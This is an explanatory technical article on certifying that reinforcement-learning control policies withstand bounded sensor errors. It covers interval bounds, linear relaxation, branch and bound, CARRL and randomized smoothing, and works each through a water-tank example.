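# Certified robustness of reinforcement-learning policies to bounded errors in their observations

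## Corrupted sensor readings and the kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning trains a program to control something by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Researchers have applied it to video games, robots and self-driving cars. These programs act on sensor readings, and even small errors in the readings can change what they do. Research on certified robustness tries to prove that no error up to a stated size can cause more than a certain amount of damage.

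Very small errors can make a policy fail. Zhang, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, tested a program that won the video game Pong with the maximum score of +21 on an undisturbed screen. When an attacker shifted the brightness of each pixel by at most 1/255 of the full range, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record, the program scored −21, the lowest possible score.

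### A tank and its policy

As an example, a pump fills a storage tank that customers draw from. Three instruments measure the tank's level, inflow and outflow, and each reading is scaled so that 1.0 is the instrument's full span. Once a second, a neural network (a mathematical function whose many internal numbers are adjusted during training) uses the three readings to set the pump to off, low or high.

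The *state* is the tank's real condition, and the *observation* is the instruments' reading of it. The network is the *policy*, the rule that turns an observation into an *action*, here a pump setting. The *reward* is 1 for each second the level lies between 0.20 and 0.80, and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one complete run, which lasts 100 seconds for the tank, so a perfect run earns 100. A guarantee's *horizon*, H, is the number of time steps it covers. Many tasks discount later rewards by a fixed factor per step, but rewards in the tank task are not discounted.

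Many policies choose actions using *Q-values*. A Q-value is the network's estimate of the reward still to come if the controller takes a particular action now and does as well as it can afterwards. With the level at 0.76, the network might give 98 for off, 96 for low and 60 for high. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it sets the pump to off.

Suppose a flow of 1.0 would change the tank's level by 0.01 per second. Customers draw a steady 0.20, and the pump delivers 0.40 on low and 0.80 on high. The level therefore rises by 0.002 per second on low and falls at the same rate with the pump off. Suppose also that, at this rate of draw, the trained policy switches the pump off whenever the level reads 0.75 or more, and chooses high only when it reads below 0.40.

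### How a false reading changes the real level

The standard model of corrupted readings comes from the same 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. It builds on the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a control task, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. The *state-adversarial* version places an attacker between the instruments and the policy. If the true state is s, the attacker adds an error δ and the policy acts on s + δ. The next state and the reward still depend only on the true s and the policy's action.

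The error δ is an observation perturbation, and it need not come from a person. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, give the example of satellite positioning in a car, where the reading is always slightly wrong but the error does not change where the car is. They also warn that some papers use "robust reinforcement learning" for a different problem, in which the plant departs from its model. For example, a worn pump might deliver less than its setting. A guarantee about observation perturbations does not cover such a change in the plant.

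Suppose the tank's true level is 0.76 and the attacker subtracts 0.02, so the policy reads 0.74. At that reading, low has the highest Q-value, so the pump runs when it should have stopped. A second later the true level is 0.762, instead of the 0.758 that a correct reading would have led to. The attacker changed only the reading, but the water is now higher as a result, and the next decision starts from that level even if the next reading is correct. One such second does no harm, but several in a row can carry the tank past its limit.

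This failure often comes from the neural network, which can respond erratically to tiny changes of input, but it can also occur without one. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a small grid world in which the policy is an exact table and is optimal when readings are accurate. An attacker who may report a neighbouring square instead of the true one can repeatedly steer that policy into a trap. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same point with two bridges over a valley. The short, narrow bridge is the better choice in clear weather, and the long, wide one is better in fog. Like the narrow bridge, a tank policy that tends to keep the level at 0.79 is risky when observations are unreliable, however smooth its network is.

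### Measuring the errors

A guarantee requires a limit on the size of the attacker's error, which is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the error's largest component, ignoring signs. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared components. If the attacker lowers the level reading by 0.03, leaves the inflow reading alone and raises the outflow reading by 0.04, the error has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04 and an ℓ2 norm of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

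The choice of norm matters because ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits permit different attacks. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.04 lets the attacker shift all three readings by 0.04 at once, an error whose ℓ2 norm is about 0.069. This gap grows with the number of sensors, so a limit in one norm can't be compared with a limit in the other without conversion.

Bounds also differ in the period they cover. A *per-step bound*, ε, limits the error at each time step separately, so the attacker can use the full allowance at every step. It resembles the accuracy figure on an instrument's data sheet. Nakanishi and colleagues note that most work on training robust policies uses a per-step bound in the ℓ∞ norm. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a framework for certifying policies, uses one in the ℓ2 norm.

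A *total budget*, B, limits the combined error over an episode. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) squares the ℓ2 norm of the error at each step, adds up the squares and requires the square root of the sum to be at most B. With B = 0.10, the tank's attacker could shift the level reading by 0.10 in a single second or by 0.01 in each of the 100 seconds. If the error is spread evenly, the same budget therefore allows less per second as the horizon grows. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) also uses a budget for the whole episode, and extends it to other norms that add up powers of the errors.

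In the tank example, the outcome can depend sharply on ε. Suppose the true level starts at 0.76 and the attacker can corrupt only the level reading. With ε = 0.02, the attacker can delay the switch-off until the true level reaches 0.77, where the lowest reading the attacker can produce is 0.75 and the pump goes off. The level then hovers just below 0.77, and the total reward is the full 100. With ε = 0.06, the attacker can keep the pump on low until the level reaches 0.81. The policy receives reward at the 21 levels from 0.76 to 0.80, but the tank then stays outside the permitted range for the rest of the episode, so the total is 21. For this tank, the harm begins as soon as ε exceeds 0.05, the distance between the policy's switching point and the upper limit.

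### What the attacker can see

A *non-adaptive* attacker fixes every error before the episode begins, while an *adaptive* attacker chooses each error after seeing what the plant and the policy have done so far. The two are equally dangerous for the tank as described, because nothing in it is random and anyone who knows the policy can calculate the whole episode beforehand. If the customers' draw varied randomly, the adaptive attacker would have an advantage, because he could watch the level and hold back his errors until it came near 0.75.

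Timing matters most under a total budget. Suppose an attacker wants to drive the tank from 0.76 past 0.80. Shifting the level reading by 0.06 at each of the 21 decisions uses a budget of about 0.27. Subtracting only enough to keep the reading under 0.75, a little over 0.01 at first and a little over 0.05 at the end, uses about 0.15. Kumar and colleagues point out that timing matters in Pong too, because the outcome depends on the moments when the ball approaches the paddle, so a sensible attacker saves the budget for them.

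Their paper also identifies a difficulty with several certification methods that deliberately add random noise to the readings and reason about the policy's average behaviour under that noise. In a single decision, such as labelling one image, the attacker must choose an error before the noise is added. Over an episode, the action at one step can reveal something about the noise, and the attacker can use this to choose the next error. A proof that assumes errors fixed in advance does not cover this attacker, so the mathematics for image classifiers cannot be applied unchanged.

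The attacker in the 2020 model falls between the two. Its error may depend on the current state, but it follows a fixed rule that ignores the past. Under a per-step bound, this restriction weakens the attacker little. Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the fact that, against a fixed policy without memory, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the rewards reversed. To act optimally in such a process, the attacker needs to know only the current state and, in a short episode, the time remaining. Under a total budget, it must also track how much of the budget it has used.

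### What a certificate proves

Testing a policy against known attacks does not guarantee that it will withstand new ones. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and tested it on two simulated walking robots. The strongest earlier attack had left the robots with a small positive reward, but the new one made them run backwards and earn a large negative reward. It also lowered the rewards of agents trained to be robust, including agents trained with the method of the 2020 paper.

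A *certificate* is a proven statement that holds for every perturbation within the stated bound. The largest perturbation for which it holds is its *certified radius*. Wu and colleagues distinguish two things one might certify.

An *action certificate* proves that the policy would choose the same action for every reading within a given radius of one observation. For a pump with continuously variable speed, it proves that the speed would stay within a stated range for those readings. It does not prove that the action is a good one. At a true level of 0.76, the tank's policy is 0.01 from its switching point, so the radius for errors in the level reading is 0.01. At 0.60, the radius is just under 0.15.

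A *reward certificate* proves a lower bound on the total reward over a whole episode. One way to obtain it is to certify every action, since the reward cannot change if no action can. But as Kumar and colleagues observe, this argument yields nothing useful once a single step fails, because a changed action leads to states that nobody has checked. In the tank example with ε = 0.02, the action certificate fails at the first second because 0.02 exceeds the radius of 0.01, yet no attack of that size on the level reading reduces the total reward. For an operator who cares about the tank and not about individual pump settings, a reward certificate is more relevant than an action certificate, but it is much harder to obtain.

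Certificates also differ in how certain they are. A *deterministic* certificate follows from calculation alone, for instance from limits on what the network can output over a range of readings. A *statistical* certificate relies on sampling and comes with a confidence level. Kumar and colleagues played 10,000 episodes with noise added to the readings and derived lower bounds on the reward with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% is the chance that the sampled episodes were misleading, not the share of attacks that succeed.

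Their bound also applies to the average reward over many episodes, so a single episode may fall below it. Wu and colleagues offer bounds on the average, on a chosen percentile and on the worst single outcome. Li and colleagues bound a risk-averse score that penalizes widely varying rewards. Two certificates with the same number for the same tank may therefore provide different guarantees.

A lower bound on reward is *sound* if it does not exceed the true worst case, and *loose* if it is sound but far below the true worst case. For the tank with ε = 0.06 on the level reading, the true worst case is a reward of 21. A bound of 40 would be unsound, a bound of 20 is sound and close to the true value, and a bound of 0 is sound but too loose to be useful.

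For a real network, nobody knows the exact worst-case performance. A certificate gives a lower bound on it, and the best attack found so far gives an upper bound. The gap between the two can be wide. In the Pong tests of Zhang and colleagues (2020), one agent kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, although the method could certify none of its actions. Kumar and colleagues found that their noise-protected agents did considerably better under attack than the certificates guaranteed, but could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

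## Bounding the policy network's output over a range of readings

Because the tank policy's switching point is known, a single subtraction gives the certified radius. We can't read such a point directly from a real neural network, and testing readings one at a time never covers all of them. A proof has to cover the whole range at once, by calculating bounds on the network's output that hold for every reading in the range.

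The calculation follows the structure of the network, which usually alternates between two operations. First, a linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. This gives Wx + b, where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the list of constants. An activation function then transforms each result separately. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A *neuron* is one of the linear layer's sums together with its activation function.

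### Interval bound propagation

The method that needs the least computation works through the network from the readings to the output, finding a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) describes it for image classifiers, but the steps are the same for a policy.

Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, each reading lies in an interval with centre x and half-width ε. A linear layer turns the centre into Wx + b and the half-width into |W|ε, where |W| is the weight matrix W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The half-width depends on absolute values because the attacker can push each reading in whichever direction does more harm. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so applying it to an interval's lower and upper limits gives the limits of its output. For example, an interval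 from −0.1 to 0.3 becomes an interval from 0 to 0.3. The next linear layer takes these new intervals as input, and the process repeats until the output. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

A greedy policy chooses action A over action B when A's Q-value minus B's is positive. If the lower bound on this difference over the range of readings is positive for every other action B, the policy chooses A at every reading in the range. This guarantee is an action certificate.

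As an example, take a miniature network with two readings, x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, and an ε of 0.1. It has two neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.6)

The Q-value of action A is 2·h1 + h2 + 0.1, and that of action B is h1 + 2·h2. The first minus the second is h1 − h2 + 0.1. With correct readings, h1 is 0.3 and h2 is 0.1, so the difference is 0.30 and the policy chooses A.

Each neuron's two weights have absolute values of 1, so the half-width of its input is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The input to h1 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The input to h2 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and ReLU raises the lower limit to 0. The smallest h1 and the largest h2 give a lower bound on the difference of 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.10. This is negative, so the method cannot certify the action.

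Bounding the two Q-values separately would have given an even looser bound. A's Q-value is at least 0.3 and B's is at most 1.1, so the lower bound on A's Q-value minus B's would have been −0.80. Gowal and colleagues avoid this extra looseness by merging the subtraction into the last linear layer, as the example does.

A certificate can fail even when no attack exists, as happens here. The neuron h1 falls to 0.1 only if x1 is 0.4 and x2 is 0.3, while h2 reaches 0.3 only if x1 is 0.6 and x2 is 0.3, so both cannot happen at once. When both neurons are positive, x1 cancels out and the difference is 0.7 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.10 because x2 is at most 0.3. When h2 is zero, the difference is larger than 0.10. The exact minimum is therefore +0.10, and no error within the limit can change the action.

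The interval method misses this because it keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and doesn't record that h1 and h2 depend on the same readings. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) notes more generally that the method bounds each neuron independently, so usually no single perturbation produces the final bound.

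*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how much precision intervals lose in networks without activation functions. With two layers of weights, W1 followed by W2, the true half-width of the output is |W2·W1|ε, whereas intervals give |W2|·|W1|ε. The interval result can be wider because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling. In the example, the true half-width is 0.2 and the interval one is 0.4. Before training, the ratio of the true half-width to the interval one shrinks polynomially with layer width and exponentially with depth. Intervals are therefore of little use on an ordinary deep network, although training can make a network much better suited to them.

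If there are more than two actions, the bounds can be informative even when certification fails. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) uses intervals to list the actions that a perturbation might induce. It leaves out any action whose highest possible Q-value is below another action's lowest. For the tank at 0.76, the list might contain off and low but not high. The operator would then know that a false reading could keep the pump running but not set it to full power.

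Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, apply the idea to a radio that chooses its frequency and power while its measurements of the jammers are slightly wrong. They narrow the ranges of the Q-values until the best action's range no longer overlaps any other. This is stricter than a certificate requires, because the best action's Q-value can exceed another's at every possible reading even when their ranges overlap, as in the miniature network.

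### Linear relaxation

A tighter method expresses each neuron's limits as formulas in the readings, so that shared terms can cancel. If a ReLU neuron's input is positive over the whole range, its output equals its input, and if the input is always negative, the output is zero. Both cases are straight lines and need no approximation. ReLU complicates the method when the input can have either sign. The neuron is then *undecided*, and the graph of its output has a bend, which *linear relaxation* encloses between two straight lines.

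For an input z between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the upper line is u/(u − l) × (z − l). It runs from an output of 0 at the lower limit to an output of u at the upper limit. For h2, l is −0.1 and u is 0.3, so the slope is 0.75 and

h2 ≤ 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 − 0.375.

The other neuron is always positive, so h1 is exactly x1 − x2. Putting both into the difference gives

h1 − h2 + 0.1 ≥ 0.25·x1 − 1.75·x2 + 0.475.

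The minimum of such a formula over the range of readings is easy to find. Its value at the observed readings is 0.25, and an ℓ∞ error of 0.1 can lower it by at most 0.1 × (0.25 + 1.75) = 0.20. The lower bound is therefore +0.05, so the action is certain to stay the same. The coefficient of x1 shrank from 1 to 0.25 because most of it cancelled. The bound is still below the exact value of 0.10 because the upper line lies above the true output of h2 in the middle of its range.

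The same formula applies to an ℓ2 limit. An ℓ2 error of 0.1 can subtract at most 0.1 × √(0.25² + 1.75²), or about 0.177, which leaves a lower bound of about 0.073.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extends this to deep networks with a method called CROWN. CROWN starts with the formula for the output and replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight on that neuron. It repeats this backward through the earlier layers until the formula contains only the readings. The method also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, which many controllers use to keep an output within fixed limits.

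The choice of upper line for ReLU is obvious, but the choice of lower line is not. According to *Fastened CROWN* (2019), any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is as tight as a lower line can be. The older Fast-Lin method always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN chooses the slope for each neuron separately, which raised certified radii by up to 26% over Fast-Lin in tests by Zhang and colleagues. There is no simple rule for the best choice, since *Fastened CROWN* also reports that tighter lines around individual neurons can loosen the bound on the output.

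Linear relaxation takes more computation than interval bounds but is still practical for fairly large networks. The 2018 CROWN paper reports a running time of about one minute on a single processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. That is too long for a controller that acts every second, but networks that read a few sensors are often far smaller.

### Branch and bound

Finding the exact minimum requires treating each undecided neuron's two cases separately. In the example, only h2 is undecided. If its input is positive, the difference is 0.7 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.10. If its input is negative, h2 is zero and the difference is x1 − x2 + 0.1, which is at least 0.20 over the whole range of readings. Both lower bounds are positive, which certifies the action, and the smaller, 0.10, is the exact minimum.

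*Branch and bound* applies this to networks with many undecided neurons. It first calculates a bound that takes little computation, for instance by linear relaxation. If the bound is not positive, it splits one undecided neuron into its two cases and bounds each of them again. It keeps splitting only the cases whose bounds are still not positive. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) explains that this makes an incomplete method complete. Given enough time, a complete method either proves the property or shows that it is false.

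Splitting can take a long time because each split can double the number of cases, so 20 undecided neurons can produce about a million. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours on a network with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons, according to the CROWN paper. When Gowal and colleagues wanted exact results for their image classifiers, they gave a commercial solver ten minutes per image, used a linear relaxation if it ran out of time, and counted any image still unresolved as vulnerable. Solvers have improved a great deal since then, but Kaulen and colleagues report that they often still can't solve hard cases.

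Splitting the range of readings is an alternative to splitting neurons. With the range of x1 in the example cut into four equal pieces, intervals alone give a lower bound of +0.05 on every piece, which is enough to certify the action. Cutting the range of each of the tank's three instruments into four would make 64 small problems. This approach is impractical for a controller with camera input. A standard Pong network takes 28,224 numbers as input, so halving each range once would produce 2^28,224 pieces.

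A certified radius therefore depends on the method as well as the network. For the miniature network at these readings, intervals certify action A for any ε below 0.075 and linear relaxation certifies it for any ε below about 0.117, while the true limit is 0.15.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A controller has to choose an action even when certification fails, whereas an image classifier can flag the image as doubtful. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) proposed a method called CARRL, which uses the bounds to choose the action. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) extended CARRL and tested it more widely.

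During operation, the controller receives only the corrupted reading. But if no error exceeds ε, the true reading must lie within ε of the one it received. CARRL uses Fast-Lin to calculate a lower bound on each action's Q-value over that range, then takes the action with the highest lower bound. It needs no retraining because it only changes how the controller uses an existing network.

Suppose the tank's level reads 0.74 and ε is 0.02, so that the true level is between 0.72 and 0.76. The network might produce these Q-values, with high far below both at every level:

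| Level | Off | Low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| 0.74 | 97 | 97.5 |
| 0.76 | 98 | 96 |

A greedy policy uses the reading as given and sets the pump to low. If the extremes lie at the ends of the range, the worst case is 96 for low and 96.5 for off, so CARRL turns the pump off.

Everett and colleagues also derive a certificate that limits how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one, as measured by the network's Q-values. The loss from not knowing the true reading is at most the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one, which here is 98.5 − 96.5 = 2. This differs from an action certificate because the attacker may still be able to change which action CARRL chooses.

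The method accepts a different ε for each sensor, which matters when one input is a position and another a speed. For a sensor with Gaussian errors, Everett and colleagues suggest an ε of two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of errors. But if the tank's policy reads such a sensor 100 times per episode, about five of the errors would exceed ε, and the certificate does not apply at those moments.

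The experiments covered three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot moving at 1 metre per second had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. It chose among 11 headings and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. Its network had two layers of 64 neurons. The attacker shifted the observed position of the other agent by up to 0.23 metres, and each result is an average over 500 runs. Raising CARRL's ε reduced collisions, and it also increased the reward until ε reached about 0.1.

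In the 2020 experiments, the reward dropped sharply when CARRL's ε exceeded about 0.2. At very large values, the robot moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. The certificate is valid only if CARRL's ε is at least as large as the attacker's, so certifying the policy against the 0.23-metre attack required an ε that made the robot too cautious.

The second task was cartpole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for each step, up to 200. The network had two layers of four neurons. In the 2020 paper, perturbing all four readings by up to 0.075 lowered the ordinary policy's average reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with an ε of 0.1 restored it to 200. In the 2019 paper, random noise of up to 0.25 lowered the reward from 199 to 141, and CARRL with an ε of 0.05 raised it only to 180.

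In the third task, Pong, the attacker moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels, which made the policy place its paddle too low. CARRL shifted the ball back up by every whole number of pixels within its allowance, ran the network on each version and took the exact minimum, rather than bounding the network's output. Over 50 games per setting, the reward was highest when CARRL's allowance was close to the attacker's. This shows that the decision rule can work with a large network, but it is no evidence that linear relaxation gives useful bounds on one. The defence also relied on knowing that the attacker would only move the ball downwards.

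In the robot and cartpole tests, the attacker chose errors to mislead the ordinary greedy policy, not CARRL. An attacker who targeted CARRL's rule might have done more damage. The recovered rewards were therefore measured only against particular attacks and are not certified.

The extra computation was small. In the 2020 paper, calculating the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds for cartpole and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds for the robot. Everett and colleagues also tried a slower calculation that gives tighter bounds by considering all the straight-line limits together instead of one pair at a time. It chose the same action as CARRL in more than 99% of steps when ε was below 0.1, but the two agreed less often at larger values. In one case with a large ε, the lowest Q-value found by sampling was 0.30, while CARRL's lower bound was 0.16.

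### The estimate and the reward

Kumar and colleagues object that CARRL bounds the network's estimate of the reward, not the reward the policy earns. That estimate can be badly wrong in states the policy rarely visited in training. Lütjens and colleagues suspect that the robot ran away for this reason, since a large ε extends the range to unfamiliar states, where the network's estimates are poor.

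The 2020 paper's guarantees assume that training has produced the correct Q-values, though the paper acknowledges that real training does not quite do so. If every estimate were within a known α of the true value, one could widen the bounds by α on each side. This would leave the choice of action unchanged and raise the limit on the loss by 2α. But nobody has a general way to prove such an α for a deep network.

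Even exact Q-values would not account for errors in later readings. They measure the total reward when the controller acts optimally after the current step, but an attacker with a per-step bound can corrupt every later reading too. In the tank example, running the pump on low for one second at a level of 0.76 loses no reward if all later readings are correct, so the exact Q-value of low is the full 100. Yet an attacker who can shift the level reading by 0.06 every second can limit the greedy policy's total reward to 21. A lower bound of 100 on the Q-value of that first action would be correct but would not reflect this loss. The objection is therefore sound, and CARRL's certificate cannot serve as a reward certificate.

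### Ranges of continuous actions

CARRL compares the actions in a short list, and both papers leave continuous actions to future work. The bounds still apply to continuous actions, because CROWN gives a lower and an upper limit for every output of a network. If an output is a valve position, the result is a range of positions.

Suppose h1 − h2 + 0.1 from the miniature network sets the opening of the tank's inlet valve, where 0 is closed and 1 is fully open. With correct readings, the valve opens to 0.30. Under errors of up to 0.1, intervals place the opening between −0.10 and 0.60, or in practice between 0 and 0.60. Linear relaxation gives a lower limit of 0.05, as before. Its upper limit depends on the slope of the lower line for h2. A slope of 1 gives 0.50, Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 gives 0.525, and a slope of 0 gives 0.60. The true range is 0.10 to 0.50.

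An engineer has to set a tolerance for a continuous output, such as a valve opening, before a certified radius can be defined, because almost any error changes the output slightly. Separate actions need no tolerance because the policy either keeps its choice or changes it. If the valve opening may differ from 0.30 by up to 0.25, linear relaxation certifies the policy at an ε of 0.1, but interval bounds do not. If it may differ by only 0.20, the true range just fits within the tolerance, but linear relaxation cannot prove it.

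When a network controls several valves, bounding each one separately can be misleading, just as it can be for neurons. For example, if an inlet and an outlet valve always open together, their separate ranges could still make it look as if one can open while the other closes. As with Q-values, the solution is to bound the quantity of interest directly, which for the tank would be inflow minus outflow.

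For a single step, an operator can use the range to bound the tank's level. Suppose the valve passes a flow of 0.80 when fully open, and proportionally less otherwise. An opening between 0.05 and 0.50 then gives an inflow between 0.04 and 0.40. If customers draw 0.20, a tank at a true level of 0.76 will be between 0.7584 and 0.7620 one second later, whatever the attacker does within the limit.

The width of the output range is a poor guide to safety. A faulty policy that holds the valve fully open whatever the readings will overfill the tank, yet its range has zero width. A wide range may be harmless if the tank is half full and the next few decisions correct the level. To prove anything about the following second, one would have to propagate the whole range of possible levels through the tank's dynamics and back into the network.

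## Certifying one action by averaging over random noise

All the bounds in the previous section are calculated from the network's weights, so they become looser or slower to compute as the network grows. *Randomized smoothing* instead adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and combines the results. The combined output can change only slowly as the input changes, whatever the network's structure or weights, so the method does not need to analyze them.

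*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form for image classifiers. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the class the network chooses most often under this noise. At the time, no other certified method worked on full-resolution photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection. One of the paper's classifiers labelled 49% of the test images correctly with a guarantee that no error with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5 could change the label. An error of that size could shift one pixel by half its range.

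### Why the average changes slowly

Suppose the tank's level reads 0.74 and σ is 0.1. The noisy copies of this reading follow a bell curve centred on 0.74. If an attacker raises the reading by 0.02, the centre moves to 0.76, but the old and new curves still share 92% of their area. The average of any function with values between 0 and 1 can therefore change by at most 0.08, even if the function jumps from 0 to 1. With a σ of 0.01, the curves would share only 32% of their area, and the average could change by as much as 0.68.

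A sharper limit also depends on the average. It uses Φ(z), the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

Among functions with the same average, the average falls fastest under attack when the function equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and the attacker pushes the input straight towards the boundary. If the input is a distance d from the boundary, on the side where the function is 1, the average is Φ(d/σ). A push of length t reduces it to Φ((d − t)/σ), so σ·Φ⁻¹(average) falls by exactly t. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that this quantity cannot fall by more than t for any function with values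 between 0 and 1. The limit is in the ℓ2 norm because Gaussian noise with the same σ on every input spreads equally in all directions.

The certified radius follows directly. Let p1 be the share of noisy copies for which the network chooses the winning class, and p2 the share for the runner-up. An error of length t can lower σ·Φ⁻¹(p1) by at most t and raise σ·Φ⁻¹(p2) by at most t. The two cannot change places until 2t reaches the difference between them, so the radius is

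R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)].

We can check the formula on the tank's policy, which switches between low and off at 0.75. Assume that noise in the flow readings makes no difference. At a reading of 0.76 with a σ of 0.1, the policy chooses off for 54% of the noisy copies and low for almost all the rest. The formula then gives a radius of 0.01, which is the true distance to the switching point. Cohen and colleagues prove that the formula gives the true distance for any two-class classifier with a flat boundary, and that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two shares alone.

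### CROP's action certificate

Wu and colleagues adapt this to reinforcement learning in the part of CROP called CROP-LoAct. Instead of counting how often each action wins, they average the Q-values:

Q̃(s, a) = the average of Q(s + noise, a) over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

The averaged policy takes the action with the highest Q̃. The argument above assumes values between 0 and 1, but Q-values can cover any range, so the certificate needs an extra step. If the network's outputs lie between Vmin and Vmax, Q̃ changes by at most √(2/π) × (Vmax − Vmin)/σ per unit of ℓ2 error. This limit on the rate of change, called a *Lipschitz constant*, is valid but twice as large as the overlap of the bell curves requires.

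The final certificate uses the sharper limit instead. Wu and colleagues subtract Vmin from each averaged Q-value and divide by Vmax − Vmin, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. With q1 and q2 as the two highest rescaled values, the certified radius is

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q1) − Φ⁻¹(q2)].

Replacing q2 with a lower-ranked action's value gives the radius below which the policy cannot choose that action. A later method uses this radius to search through possible trajectories.

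The exact output range of a large network is unknown, so Wu and colleagues estimate it by running sample episodes and recording the Q-values. They then clip the network's outputs to the estimated range, replacing any value above its maximum, Vmax, with Vmax and any value below its minimum, Vmin, with Vmin. The certificate stays valid even if the estimate is poor, because the clipped outputs always lie within the range. But it covers a policy that acts on clipped values, and a range that is too narrow can erase the difference in value between two good actions.

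### A worked example

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the estimated range is 90 to 100. At one reading, the averaged Q-values are 97 for off and 95 for low, and the value for high is much lower. The rescaled values for off and low are 0.70 and 0.50. Φ⁻¹(0.70) is 0.524 and Φ⁻¹(0.50) is 0, so the radius is 0.05 × 0.524, or about 0.026. The Lipschitz constant alone gives a radius of about 0.013.

This calculation treats the averages as known exactly, but in practice they come from a finite number of noisy copies. Wu and colleagues allow for the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true one. On the rescaled values, the margin is √(ln(1/α)/(2m)), where m is the number of copies and α is the accepted chance of error. With their settings of m = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the margin is about 0.012.

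Lowering q1 and raising q2 by this margin gives 0.688 and 0.512, and the radius falls to about 0.023. Each limit holds with 95% confidence. Both hold with at least 90% confidence, because their 5% chances of error add up to at most 10%.

A wider range makes the certificate much weaker. A network's estimates can exceed the tank task's true maximum of 100, so suppose the range had been 45 to 145. Averaged Q-values of 97 and 95 would then become 0.52 and 0.50. With exact averages, the radius would be only 0.0025, about a tenth of the earlier figure. With 10,000 copies there would be no certificate, because the lower limit for off, 0.508, would be below the upper limit for low, 0.512. A certificate requires the two averages to differ by more than twice the margin, which is about 0.024 here. Halving the margin takes four times as many copies.

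Hoeffding's inequality often gives a wider margin than necessary, because the margin doesn't depend on how much the noisy Q-values vary. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) recommends the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variation, for classifiers whose outputs vary little under noise. For rescaled Q-values with a standard deviation of 0.05, this inequality would cut the margin from 0.012 to about 0.002. That would be enough to certify an action valued at 0.52 over one valued at 0.50, although the radius would still be only about 0.002.

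Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, object to depending on an estimated range of Q-values and return to counting votes. Each noisy copy gives 1 to the action with the highest Q-value and 0 to the others, so the averages lie between 0 and 1 without rescaling. If "off" beats "low" by two points on nearly every copy, it receives nearly every vote and a large certified radius, however wide the range of Q-values is.

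But voting doesn't account for how much better or worse one action is than another. If low is slightly better on 90% of the copies and disastrous on the other 10%, voting chooses low, whereas averaging the Q-values may choose off.

### How much noise to add

Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing σ. More noise makes the averaged Q-values change more slowly, which increases the radius for a given gap. But it also mixes in readings from further away, where other actions may be better, and this narrows the gap.

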